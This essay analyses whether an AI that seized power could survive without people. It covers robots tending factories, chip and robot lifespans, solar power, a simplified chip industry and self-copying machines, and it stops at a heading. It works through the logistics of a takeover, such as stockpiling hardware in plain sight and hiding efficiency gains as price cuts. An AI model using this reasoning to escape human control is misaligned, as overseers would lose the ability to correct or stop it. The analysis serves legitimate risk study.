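Mobile robots could do much of what fixed cells now need people for. They could load parts, change a spool of wire, clear a jam, take away finished goods and press the button that restarts an arm after a safety stop. Many of these jobs take less skill than the cell's own work. A robot that cannot solder a cable might still be able to put motors where the soldering arm can reach them.

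For a rough estimate of how many cells a small fleet could look after, suppose each cell needs a two-minute visit every 12 minutes, as in Pohang. A robot that never stopped could look after six cells, or three if it spent half its time charging. Suppose also that after every five days of work, a robot needs a day of repair by another robot. Breakdowns and repairs would then take up a third of the fleet's time, leaving enough for about two cells per robot.

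On these assumptions, the 50,000 or so humanoids made in 2026 could tend about 100,000 cells if all of them could do the work. Automatic feeders would let each robot tend more cells, about 20 if each cell needed only one two-minute visit every two hours.

Frequent breakdowns would not necessarily ruin this plan. Lee himself said that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could constantly repair or replace them even if they broke down every week. But the essential sites are scattered across the world, so a robot loading a cell in Germany could not also repair a cable in Chile that afternoon.

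Location would also be a problem in the short run. Few of the humanoids shipped in 2026 are next to the machines an AI would want to run, so someone or something would have to transport the rest there.

Repairs would be another weak point. A person on site fixed the solder jam in Pohang in about five minutes. A robot might need many attempts and could damage the feeder while learning. The robots would also have to repair each other's hands, which are among their most delicate parts.

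Even if it were well maintained, the Pohang line would need copper, circuit boards and solder from other plants, which would need supplies and repairs of their own. Mobile robots can keep a factory working with what it has, but they do not enable it to make everything it needs.

An AI would gain much more from a takeover if companies had already put capable mobile robots beside their fixed machines. The robots would be in the right buildings, with chargers and spare parts, and would have practised loading and repair while people were there to correct their mistakes. The Mercedes pilot is a small step in that direction. Companies would take more steps openly and for ordinary commercial reasons, but each one would increase what an AI could do with the factories if it seized them.

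## Surviving on existing chips, power equipment and spare parts

An AI that seized a few automated plants would still be unable to make new chips. But the chips it was already using would go on working for years after the last engineer went home. It could therefore be past the break without yet being self-sufficient, provided that its hardware stock lasted longer than the rebuilding took:

T_stock > T_rebuild

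T_stock is the time until too much equipment has failed for the AI to keep rebuilding, and T_rebuild is the time it needs to restore production. The condition must hold for every kind of part, so a thirty-year supply of chips is not enough if the cooling pumps run out after five years and the robots cannot make more. For chips, one pessimistic estimate of T_rebuild is Lee's guess that restarting the plants without their staff could take decades.

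### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued with a reader of one of his essays about whether an AI could survive on existing equipment. The reader thought that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The reader also thought an AI that wrecked civilisation before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover.

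Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving one chip that runs an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, a solar panel to power it, and two robots that the AI controls remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scrap. Byrnes asked what would break within months, since solar cells work for thirty years and GPUs reportedly last for decades.

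The reader answered that without people, the grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The reader cited two Reddit comments, though Heninger also makes the general point that the grid needs operators.

Byrnes pointed out that he had put a solar panel in the story so that the AI would not need the grid. He admitted that home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could keep such a system running with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels, so his AI should be able to as well.

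The reader had not realised that the AI was off the grid, and conceded that in that case it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

The reader conceded too much, because rebuilding too slowly could doom the AI. It would have only as long as its hardware lasted, so Byrnes was wrong to say it would have "all the time in the world". If rebuilding took even 300 years, every chip and panel in the story would fail long before the work was finished.

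It would also need more than one panel, because the graphics card Byrnes has in mind draws up to 450 watts, or nearly 11 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt panel in a fairly sunny place produces about 1.6 kilowatt-hours a day, so the card alone needs seven. To run through the 16 hours or so a day when the panels produce little, it would need about a dozen ordinary car batteries, or a small part of one electric car's battery. None of this is hard to find in an empty suburb. Running 10,000 data-centre chips and their cooling would take roughly 10 megawatts day and night, which would require a solar farm with a peak output of about 50 megawatts and a very large set of batteries.

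The panels would probably outlast everything attached to them. They typically lose about half a per cent of their output each year, so after thirty years they would still produce about 86 per cent of their original output. Manufacturers often guarantee panels for 25 years, but guarantee many inverters and most home batteries for only about ten. Inverters turn a panel's direct current into the alternating current that buildings use. An AI could do without either inverters or batteries. Computers run on direct current internally, so simpler converters could replace the inverters, and an AI without batteries could stop every night. Working only in good sunlight would make it about three times slower, which would lengthen T_rebuild while the hardware continued to age.

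### How much computing each AI needs

In his story, Byrnes also assumes that one chip can run a human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming computer of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, would be enough. He assumed that researchers would already have spent a few years making the software efficient.

He estimates that between 10 trillion and 100 trillion signals cross the connections between neurons in a human brain each second. He counts one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives at most 100 trillion operations a second. The card can do 83 trillion, which is close enough for such a rough estimate. He also guesses that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second.

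Both numbers could be wrong. The report from which Byrnes took his method allows up to 100 operations per signal, and at that rate the AI would need about 120 cards. In 2024 he raised his memory estimate to 100 gigabytes, more than one card can hold, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books. He did not change his headline probability. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3,600 cards, for an AI that would only have to pass an easier test. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were not allowing for better algorithms.

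He concedes that his robot story "basically falls apart" if every robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. A single AI might direct several robots at once by leaving routine movements to simpler software, but that would reduce the number of GPUs needed per robot only by some fixed factor.

Suppose that 10 million suitable chips survive and that rebuilding industry takes at least 10,000 human-level AIs working at once. If each AI needs one chip, the stock is 1,000 times the minimum. If each needs 100, it is ten times the minimum. If each needs 3,600, the stock can run only about 2,800 AIs, which is too few to rebuild industry even before any chips wear out.

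### What crude robots could repair

Byrnes thinks crude robots would be enough. He mentions a $20,000 robot without fingers, built by students, that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person steers it. Robot hands are still far worse than human hands at delicate work, but much data centre maintenance consists of pulling out one tray and sliding in another. The AI could also use parts from two broken servers to make one that works.

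Building robots from scrap is a bigger assumption. Another reader objected that each generation would be less reliable and less precise than the last, and that the work would wear out the original robots. Suppose the first robot can build four others before it fails, and each later robot can build only 80 per cent as many as its maker did. Each robot in the seventh generation would build barely one replacement, and each in the eighth would build fewer than one. The largest generation would have about 150 robots, and the population would then die out.

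The AI could avoid some of this decline by using salvaged factory parts for the joints and motors, and by keeping its best robots for the most precise work. Human engineers have also often built machine tools more accurate than the ones they started with. But this took many years, and the engineers' hands, unlike a robot's, could heal.

Robots could therefore run out well before chips. Suppose an AI has all of the 50,000 or so humanoids made in 2026 and needs at least 1,000 at any time, and each one fails at random, after one year on average. The AI would fall below the minimum in just under four years. Robots that could repair each other would last longer.

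### How long chips last

Published estimates of a GPU's life run from one year to several decades. Heninger's essay for AI Impacts gives five to seven years. The lowest figure comes from an unnamed Google architect, who expected one to three years under heavy use, according to Shilov in Tom's Hardware. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to an anonymous investor's post on Twitter. The post seems to quote an interview from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars to answer questions, which would have given the architect a reason to sound certain.

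Some chips have lasted longer. Google is still running its own AI chips at full utilisation after seven or eight years, according to analysts quoted by Fortune (2025). In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020 (cited by Goedecke). Although these are companies' own statements about equipment they want investors to value, they are specific.

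Companies also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by giving that power to newer chips, and that an old chip is worthless once its electricity costs more than its output earns. An AI trying to survive would not have these financial reasons to discard a working chip.

The best long-term records come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 years of combined service by its GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 failed, either by developing memory errors or by losing their connection to the rest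 of the computer. The other 15,099 had not failed when their records ended.

These records can support very different estimates of how quickly hardware is lost. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average of 2.8 years before failure from Titan's records and assumes that 30 per cent of the world's computing hardware is lost each year. But Titan's GPUs had 4,220 failures in about 100,000 years of combined service, which is only about 4 per cent a year. That rate is too optimistic, however. Titan's operators installed more than 10,000 newer GPUs, far more than the number of old ones that had failed, so they must have removed thousands of old boards before those could fail.

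Many of the failures came at around three and a half years, and Ostrouchov and colleagues had already linked both kinds of failure to faulty resistors on the circuit boards. Very few of the newer GPUs failed while Titan was running. So a single cheap part could shorten the lives of thousands of otherwise working chips, and a stock of identical hardware might share a similar weakness without anyone knowing.

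Titan's records support Byrnes's suggestion that an AI could make its chips last by keeping them cool. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Min and colleagues found that GPUs lower down lasted longer. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same records, also finds that GPUs at the top had the worst survival. By Goedecke's reading, more than 95 per cent of GPUs in the bottom section survived three years. More than 90 per cent of those in its coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those in its warmest. Shilov's architect also said that using a GPU less would prolong its life.

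Newer chips have no record that long, and they draw far more power. The available data mostly cover interruptions, many of which do no lasting harm. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 recent Nvidia GPUs over 855 days. The machines that held them were available 99.5 per cent of the time, and operators could clear many of the errors by resetting a chip or restarting a machine. *Leto* (2026), a paper about recovering from such faults, reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training runs at ByteDance.

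Other figures are less reassuring. *Leto* also cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many serious memory errors per chip as the older A100, perhaps because it has more memory. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), engineers at IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many repairs required the manufacturer. If nobody could make those repairs, the hardware would last only 20 to 50 months on average. New equipment can be especially unreliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system of just over 1,600 newly installed chips that had 5.5 disruptions a day, or about one per chip every 290 days.

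*SLOTH* (2025) notes that ageing can slow the signals in a chip's circuits by 10 to 40 per cent, depending on how hard the chip has worked. An AI could keep using such a chip by running it at a lower speed. Heninger's figure of five to seven years therefore looks like a reasonable average for well-kept chips. Byrnes's "decades" is possible for some of them, but nobody has run modern AI chips for long enough to know.

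### What a thousandfold reserve buys

How long a stock lasts depends on its size, the average life of its parts and whether they fail at random or wear out together. If chips fail at random, with an average life of L years, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/L)

where N₀ is the number at the start. If the AI needs at least M chips, it reaches that minimum when t = L × ln(N₀/M). With an average life of six years and a stock 1,000 times the minimum, this gives 6 × ln 1,000, or about 41 years.

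Titan's GPUs became more likely to fail as they aged. If failures were random, a ten-year-old chip would be no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts still working after t years is e^(−(t/η)^k). The parameter η sets the typical lifetime, and k measures how tightly failures cluster around it. A k of 1 gives random failure. Min and colleagues' results correspond to a k of 5 for lost connections and about 7 for the main cluster of memory errors.

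The table compares random failure with a k of 5, keeping the average life at six years.

| Stock at the start, relative to the minimum | Random failures | Wear-out, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 years | 7.7 years |
| 100 times | 28 years | 8.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 41 years | 9.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 55 years | 10.2 years |

With a k of 7, a thousandfold reserve lasts only 8.5 years. A huge stock therefore helps a lot if chips fail at random but hardly at all if they wear out at a similar age. If rebuilding the chip industry took thirty years, an AI with a thousandfold reserve would survive in the random case, but in the other it would run out of working chips about twenty years too soon.

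The wear-out column assumes that every chip ages from the first day, whether or not the AI is using it. If chips age mainly through use, the AI could run a few and store the rest, and a thousandfold reserve could last for many chip lifetimes. The workload data in *SLOTH* suggest this would work for some kinds of ageing, but a resistor that corrodes in air would still fail in storage.

An AI that switched off and stored 99 per cent of its chips would also have 99 per cent fewer copies of itself working on how to make new ones. It might do better to use all its chips at first, while it had the most to learn, and store them as the work came to depend more on slow physical construction than on thinking.

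### Building a simpler chip industry

T_rebuild could be much shorter than Lee fears if an AI did not have to recreate today's chip industry. Another reader objected that modern supply chains are extremely complex and allow almost no error. Byrnes replied that companies designed these supply chains to make chips cheaply in large numbers, so we can learn little from them about how simple a supply chain could be.

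Byrnes's example is lithography, the step that prints a circuit onto silicon. Advanced plants do this with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines people make. Byrnes suggests using electron-beam machines instead, which draw the circuit one spot at a time with a very fine beam. He thinks they are far easier to build and can draw finer details, but they are so slow that no company would use them for mass production. He imagines an AI filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them.

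The slowness follows from simple physics. Each square centimetre of the pattern needs a certain amount of electric charge, and a finely focused beam carries very little current:

time = charge per square centimetre × area drawn ÷ beam current

Plausible values for fine work are a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a beam current of one nanoampere. A large AI chip covers about eight square centimetres, and the beam might have to draw on half of that. At those values, one layer takes 400,000 seconds, or 4.6 days, and a chip with 60 such layers takes about nine months. An ultraviolet machine can print a layer on roughly 200 wafers an hour, each with some 60 large chips, so an AI would need more than a million single-beam machines to match its output.

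But it might not have to match even one. Suppose it needs 10,000 working chips that last six years on average. It must replace about 1,700 a year. If half the chips it makes are faulty, each machine produces about two good ones every three years, so it needs about 2,500 machines. That would be a large project for a population of robots, but it would take far fewer than millions of machines.

The number of machines needed rises in proportion to the computing each AI needs. If 10,000 AIs need 3,600 chips each, the same calculation gives about nine million machines. Byrnes's simple chip industry therefore depends on one chip being able to run a human-level AI, as he believes. Machines with many beams would reduce the total but are harder to build. Chipmakers already use some to prepare the patterns for other lithography machines.

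Lithography is also only one of the difficult steps. The AI would still need very pure silicon, memory chips, dozens of chemicals, and equipment to deposit and etch each layer, and it would lack much of the tacit knowledge these steps require. Slow production would also slow its learning. A small test circuit might take days to draw, but an AI that made full-sized chips one at a time could wait nine months to discover a mistake in the last layer.

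The AI could choose older and coarser chip designs, which are easier to make. Each chip would then do less computing, so the AI would need more of them. Byrnes is probably right that a minimal chip industry would be much simpler than the present one, but nobody has built one or even designed one in detail. An estimate of ten years for T_rebuild is as hard to rule out as an estimate of fifty.

### A reserve that grows in public

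An AI that planned to survive on existing hardware would not have to stockpile it secretly, because companies add to the supply whenever they open a data centre. Byrnes made a related point in 2023 about efforts to control AI by limiting access to chips. He argued that if one gaming card is enough, the necessary hardware has already spread all over the world.

Counts of chips in service would also leave out part of the reserve. Princeton CITP describes companies unplugging chips that no longer earn enough to cover their electricity costs, and those chips may still be able to run for years.

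If chips fail at random, doubling the stock adds about four years to its life, but if they wear out at a similar age, it adds only about two months. Constant construction also helps an AI by keeping the stock young. If the number of chips doubled every year and companies scrapped none, half of them would always be less than a year old, and an AI that lost human help could nearly always keep running for most of a chip's full lifetime.

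Software could extend that time without new hardware. If an AI learned to run on a tenth as many chips, its existing stock could shrink by a further factor of ten before it ran short. If chips failed at random and lasted six years on average, that would add almost fourteen years. Software companies constantly look for such savings because they make AI cheaper to run, so an improvement that ended an AI's dependence on humans might look like an ordinary price cut.

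An AI would need robots as well as software, because something has to swap the servers, move the panels and build the first chipmaking machines. But if it had a large reserve of chips, it might need only enough robots to start this work, and one or two years of normal robot sales could supply them.

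## A sudden advance in manufacturing technology

An AI that survived on its existing chips would still have to rebuild much of today's industry before those chips wore out. It could skip most of that work if it could make things without mines, chip plants and thousands of specialised suppliers. Algae already reproduce without any of these. A single-celled alga contains all the machinery it needs to make another alga, and with sunlight, air, water and a few minerals it can divide into two within a day.

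Engineers and futurists have suggested several ways to build something comparable: tiny machines that assemble molecules, organisms redesigned to do industrial work, and compact factories that make all their own parts. Any of these could quickly free AI systems from human labour, but only if it supplied what the AIs run on, including replacement chips, and not just more copies of itself.

### Thirty-three doublings

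Suppose an AI has one kilogram of self-copying machines and needs 10 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the weight of the vehicles that carmakers produce in a year. The total must grow ten-billion-fold, which takes about 33 doublings.

| Doubling time | From 1 kilogram to 10 million tonnes | From 100 tonnes to 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 33 hours | 17 hours |
| One day | 33 days | 17 days |
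| Six weeks | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| One year | 33 years | 17 years |

Ordinary robot factories, which might double in about a year, would need to start with much more than a kilogram of machinery. But doubling every six weeks would be fast enough for an AI whose existing chips lasted six years. The last column shows how much time would remain for someone who first noticed the machines when they weighed 100 tonnes.

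Producing the first kilogram of machines would also add about seven weeks, at one doubling a day. A machine the size of a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing from a single machine to a kilogram, which would still fit in a bucket, takes another 50 doublings.

The machines' energy needs would eventually make them conspicuous, but only when their growth was nearly over. Dry plant matter stores about 20 megajoules per kilogram. If the machines took as much energy to build, the last doubling, which adds 5 million tonnes, would take 10¹⁷ joules. Suppose they ran on sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre and stored 5 per cent of it, about the best that plants manage. They would have to cover some 120,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England, to double in a day, and an area the size of Argentina to double in an hour.

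### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar, in a note for Forethought, use animals to estimate how fast self-copying machines could eventually multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated things, so Davidson and Hadshar looked for fast-breeding animals with brains. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double within days and a rat population in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

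They reach similar figures by assuming that robots become cheaper as production grows. They estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as people, about a billion times as many as had been made when they wrote. If the number of robots took a year to double at first, growth to that scale would cut the doubling time to a few days under their cautious assumption and a few hours under their middle one. Under their most aggressive assumption, it would fall below a second, an absurd result that suggests these cost curves are unreliable over such a long range.

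One reader of the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note questioned the animal comparison, asking why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time. The reader compared the claim to treating a cheetah's speed as a limit for robots. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but said the true limit might also be slower, because an animal that breeds quickly may be unable to rebuild an economy. For example, nobody can program a fly's brain as they would a computer. Davidson also noted that today's economy reinvests only about a fifth of its output. His estimates assume that all output goes into growth, so doublings would take five times as long if reinvestment stayed at its current level.

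Flies and rats are also limited as evidence because they eat food that other organisms have made. A rat colony that doubles in six weeks needs a supply of grain that doubles too, so its closure is poor. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better example because it can double in a couple of days on light, water and minerals, though it makes only more duckweed. These organisms show that fast copying, independence from suppliers and complicated behaviour are each possible, but not whether one machine could combine them.

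### Building with molecules

K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, proposed the best-known machine of this kind. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In Drexler's design, tiny devices would hold reactive molecules and push them together at a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the products to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts. The factory might fit on a desk and could build another factory.

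Drexler's factory would solve the problem of closure. A conventional factory needs castings from a foundry and electronics from a chip plant, but in Drexler's, a small set of chemical operations might make the gears, motors and computers, since the same few elements can form all of them. Drexler also argues that parts a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often, so a factory made of them would produce a million times as much for its weight.

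The early versions might still need people. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a desktop machine that would need electricity, cooling and simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane. Yudkowsky imagines more independent machines, "diamondoid bacteria" that take their energy from the sun and their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the doubling time of Drexler-style machines at about an hour. It also cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas in which such machines black out the sky in less than three days.

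Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's devices were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their exchange of letters. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes position molecules without them, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

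Smalley then pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that life in water has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would work dry and contain no enzymes, and that accurate positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still went wrong, the designer could change the molecules or their surroundings, or make something else. Smalley doubted this would help much, because he expected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

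The argument therefore depended on the length of that list, which only experiments can settle, and for years there were few experiments. A computational physicist who writes as titotal describes one project in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle set out to build a nanofactory from diamond-like material, and hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. Almost all of their published work was theoretical. In one simulation, a germanium-tipped tool was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but in four out of five attempts it pulled them off again. titotal compares the task to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In a later simulation by the project, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

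The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface was so hard to image that nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular manufacturing would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came.

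### Eighteen atoms in an X

The field has revived since then. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, used mechanical force to place carbon atoms on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Freitas and Merkle are among the researchers.

The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface with a sharp metal tip. They scattered tall molecules over a piece of silicon and used each molecule as a tool. Each tool stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on a second, hydrogen-coated piece of silicon to make the spot reactive. They knocked the iodine off a tool and lined the tool up with the spot. Then they brought the two pieces of silicon together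 in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the second piece. When they pulled the pieces apart, the carbon detached from the tool and stayed bonded to the silicon.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed nine pairs of atoms in the shape of an X, and also attached new pairs to pairs already in place, which is a small step towards building upwards. One sequence of four placements had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so the whole sequence would succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

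*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments from the same company that bear on Smalley's objection. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool left its carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Preparing the surface with hydrogen, as Cowie and colleagues did, made placement far more reliable. To remove silicon, the team made a new tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Drexler was right that a designer can make an unreliable reaction reliable by changing the conditions. But only a few reactions are known to be reliable so far, so Smalley may yet be right that the list is short.

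These experiments are still very far from a manufacturing process. A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. Placing that many two at a time takes 50,000 steps, and to have a 50% chance of getting them all right, a machine could fail only about once in 72,000 steps. It could fail more often if it corrected errors along the way, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by picking up stray silicon atoms. But their experiments took place in a vacuum, mostly at four degrees above absolute zero, with tools that chemists had made in advance. Nobody has used the method to build a moving part, let alone a device that can place atoms itself.

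The method cannot produce useful amounts of anything without machines that build more machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Even a tool that placed a million pairs of atoms a second, roughly the speed Drexler predicts, would need 800 billion years to place them all.

### Living machines

Engineered organisms have an advantage because cells already copy themselves and contain ribosomes, which can build almost any protein from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins can also make other materials, such as bone and wood. They suggest that an AI could design proteins that build more precise tools, then use those tools to work with stronger materials.

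They also argue that evolution has left plenty of room for improvement because it changes organisms by small steps, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless. This is why a nerve in the giraffe's neck runs down to the heart and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres that no engineer would choose. Proteins hold their shape mainly through weak forces because loosely held molecules are easier for evolution to modify. A designer who could change many things at once could use much stronger bonds.

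Biologists have redesigned whole organisms, but only simple ones. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium that had just 473 genes and divided about every three hours. Their first design, based mainly on what biologists already knew, did not produce a living cell. They needed three rounds of design and testing to get one, and they still did not know what 149 of its genes did. In 2021 another team showed that small clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into new clusters, which then did the same. People had to supply the loose cells, and the process died out after a few generations.

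One reader of Forethought's note proposed a far more ambitious plan, in which an AI would design insects the size of fruit flies, starting with a thousand weighing one gram in total. If they doubled every two days, they would reach a billion tonnes in 100 days. They would then merge, by a kind of metamorphosis, into 10 billion animal-like robots of 100 kilograms each, which would build ordinary mines and factories. Davidson replied that metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal rather than combining millions, and that bigger and more sophisticated animals consistently take longer to reproduce. Another reader thought that an AI that knew enough biology to design such creatures would already be superintelligent.

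The insects' rapid growth would be of little use in any case without the metamorphosis. An AI could get raw biological material without breeding it, since farmers already leave about a billion tonnes of rice straw in their fields every year, but it lacks a way to turn that material into workers that follow orders.

Engineered life would also keep evolving. Another reader noted that making products for an AI costs an organism energy, so mutants that stopped obeying would multiply faster than the rest. If the designer prevented the organisms from evolving, parasites and predators would evolve to exploit them. The organisms would also need the same scarce nutrients as other life. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay sceptical of self-copying microscopic machines, notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. An AI could avoid many of these problems by growing its organisms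 in closed tanks, but then something would have to build and maintain the tanks.

### Factories in a box

A compact self-copying factory could use familiar methods such as casting, cutting and 3D printing, without new chemistry or biology, as long as it could make every machine those methods require. A reader of titotal's essay asked why anyone would expect microscopic self-copying machines when nobody has managed large ones, which ought to be easier. Large ones are difficult because motors, bearings, cameras and chips all need different materials and processes, so the factory keeps growing as its designers add the equipment to make each part.

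RepRap, a 3D printer that hobbyists have been building since the 2000s, is a modest example of self-replication. It prints many of its own plastic parts, but people buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. NASA's proposed 100-ton lunar factory would have made a much larger share of what it needed to copy itself, but if it doubled in weight every year, it would take 17 years to grow to 10 million tons.

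Solar power would make faster growth difficult. Another of the Forethought note's readers cited studies in which a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. A factory that runs on such panels cannot double faster than that, because it must power the production of its copy's panels. Wind turbines recover the energy used to make them in about half a year. Someone else replied that duckweed recovers its energy in days, so no law of physics requires a year. Both points are correct. Together they suggest that a compact factory made with present technology would grow about as slowly as the rest of the robot economy. To end AI's dependence on people suddenly, it would need better power sources and materials as well as better closure.

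### How many experiments?

None of these machines exists, so how suddenly one could arrive depends on how long an AI would take to invent it. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could invent one with very little laboratory work. In his scenario, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and mixes the proteins it receives. They form an artificial ribosome that responds to sound, which the AI uses to build better machines, and those build still better ones. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that such engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they do not expect testing to take very long. They add that their case for the danger of superintelligence does not depend on this guess.

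Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking faster does not speed everything up equally. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same supplement, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below the hour spent in the shop. Laboratory work is like the hour in the shop, but they think a superintelligence would shorten laboratory work too, by learning more from each experiment and running more experiments in parallel.

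If thinking takes almost no time, the length of the research is the number of rounds of experiments that must run in sequence multiplied by the time each round takes.

| Rounds in sequence | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 19 years | 83 years |

An AI can run thousands of experiments in one round, but it cannot start a round until it has the results that round depends on. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that research progress in general depends on how much effort researchers can use at once, as well as on how much they have in total.

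Good theory reduces the number of rounds. Another reader of Forethought's note observed that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to learn how. The experiments at CBN Nano Technologies suggest that theory predicts the placement of atoms well in some cases and poorly in others. For the original tool on bare silicon, Blue and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.18 and 5.21 electronvolts for the two bonds most likely to decide where the carbon ended up. The difference was too small to predict which would break, and the outcome varied. Replacing the germanium with carbon raised the second figure to 5.49. The team expected this to favour removing silicon, and the new tool removed silicon every time. A clever designer could therefore avoid many experiments by choosing reactions with a wide gap between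 the bond strengths.

Moriarty's team could not get a clear image of the surface they were working on, and theory would not have solved that problem. titotal thinks an AI would run into many such problems, and would also have to wait while people ordered parts, prepared samples and maintained equipment. Accurate simulations of the chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A largely automated laboratory would help, but the AI would have to get it built without the technology it was trying to invent. One reader replied that a patient AI that nobody had noticed could wait weeks or even months for simulations. titotal's estimate of 60 years also assumes today's pace of research, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

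### Proofs and test tubes

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The reasoning this required is evidence that an AI could handle the purely intellectual part of designing a tiny factory.

But mathematics requires almost no physical work comparable to the hour in the shop. A computer can check a formal proof without a physical experiment, so an AI can test and discard ideas almost as fast as it produces them. The results in mathematics support the claim that thinking time could shrink greatly, but they are not evidence of how many rounds of experiments would remain.

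In biology, AI has reduced the number of experiments needed for some problems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often replaces months of laboratory work with a short calculation. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and found 16 that worked, which is an impressive success rate for whole genomes, and they could test the designs side by side. But the virus has only 11 genes, biologists had studied it for decades, and it relies on a living bacterium to copy it. Nobody has comparable data on artificial machines that copy themselves.

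### What Cotra and Lee expect

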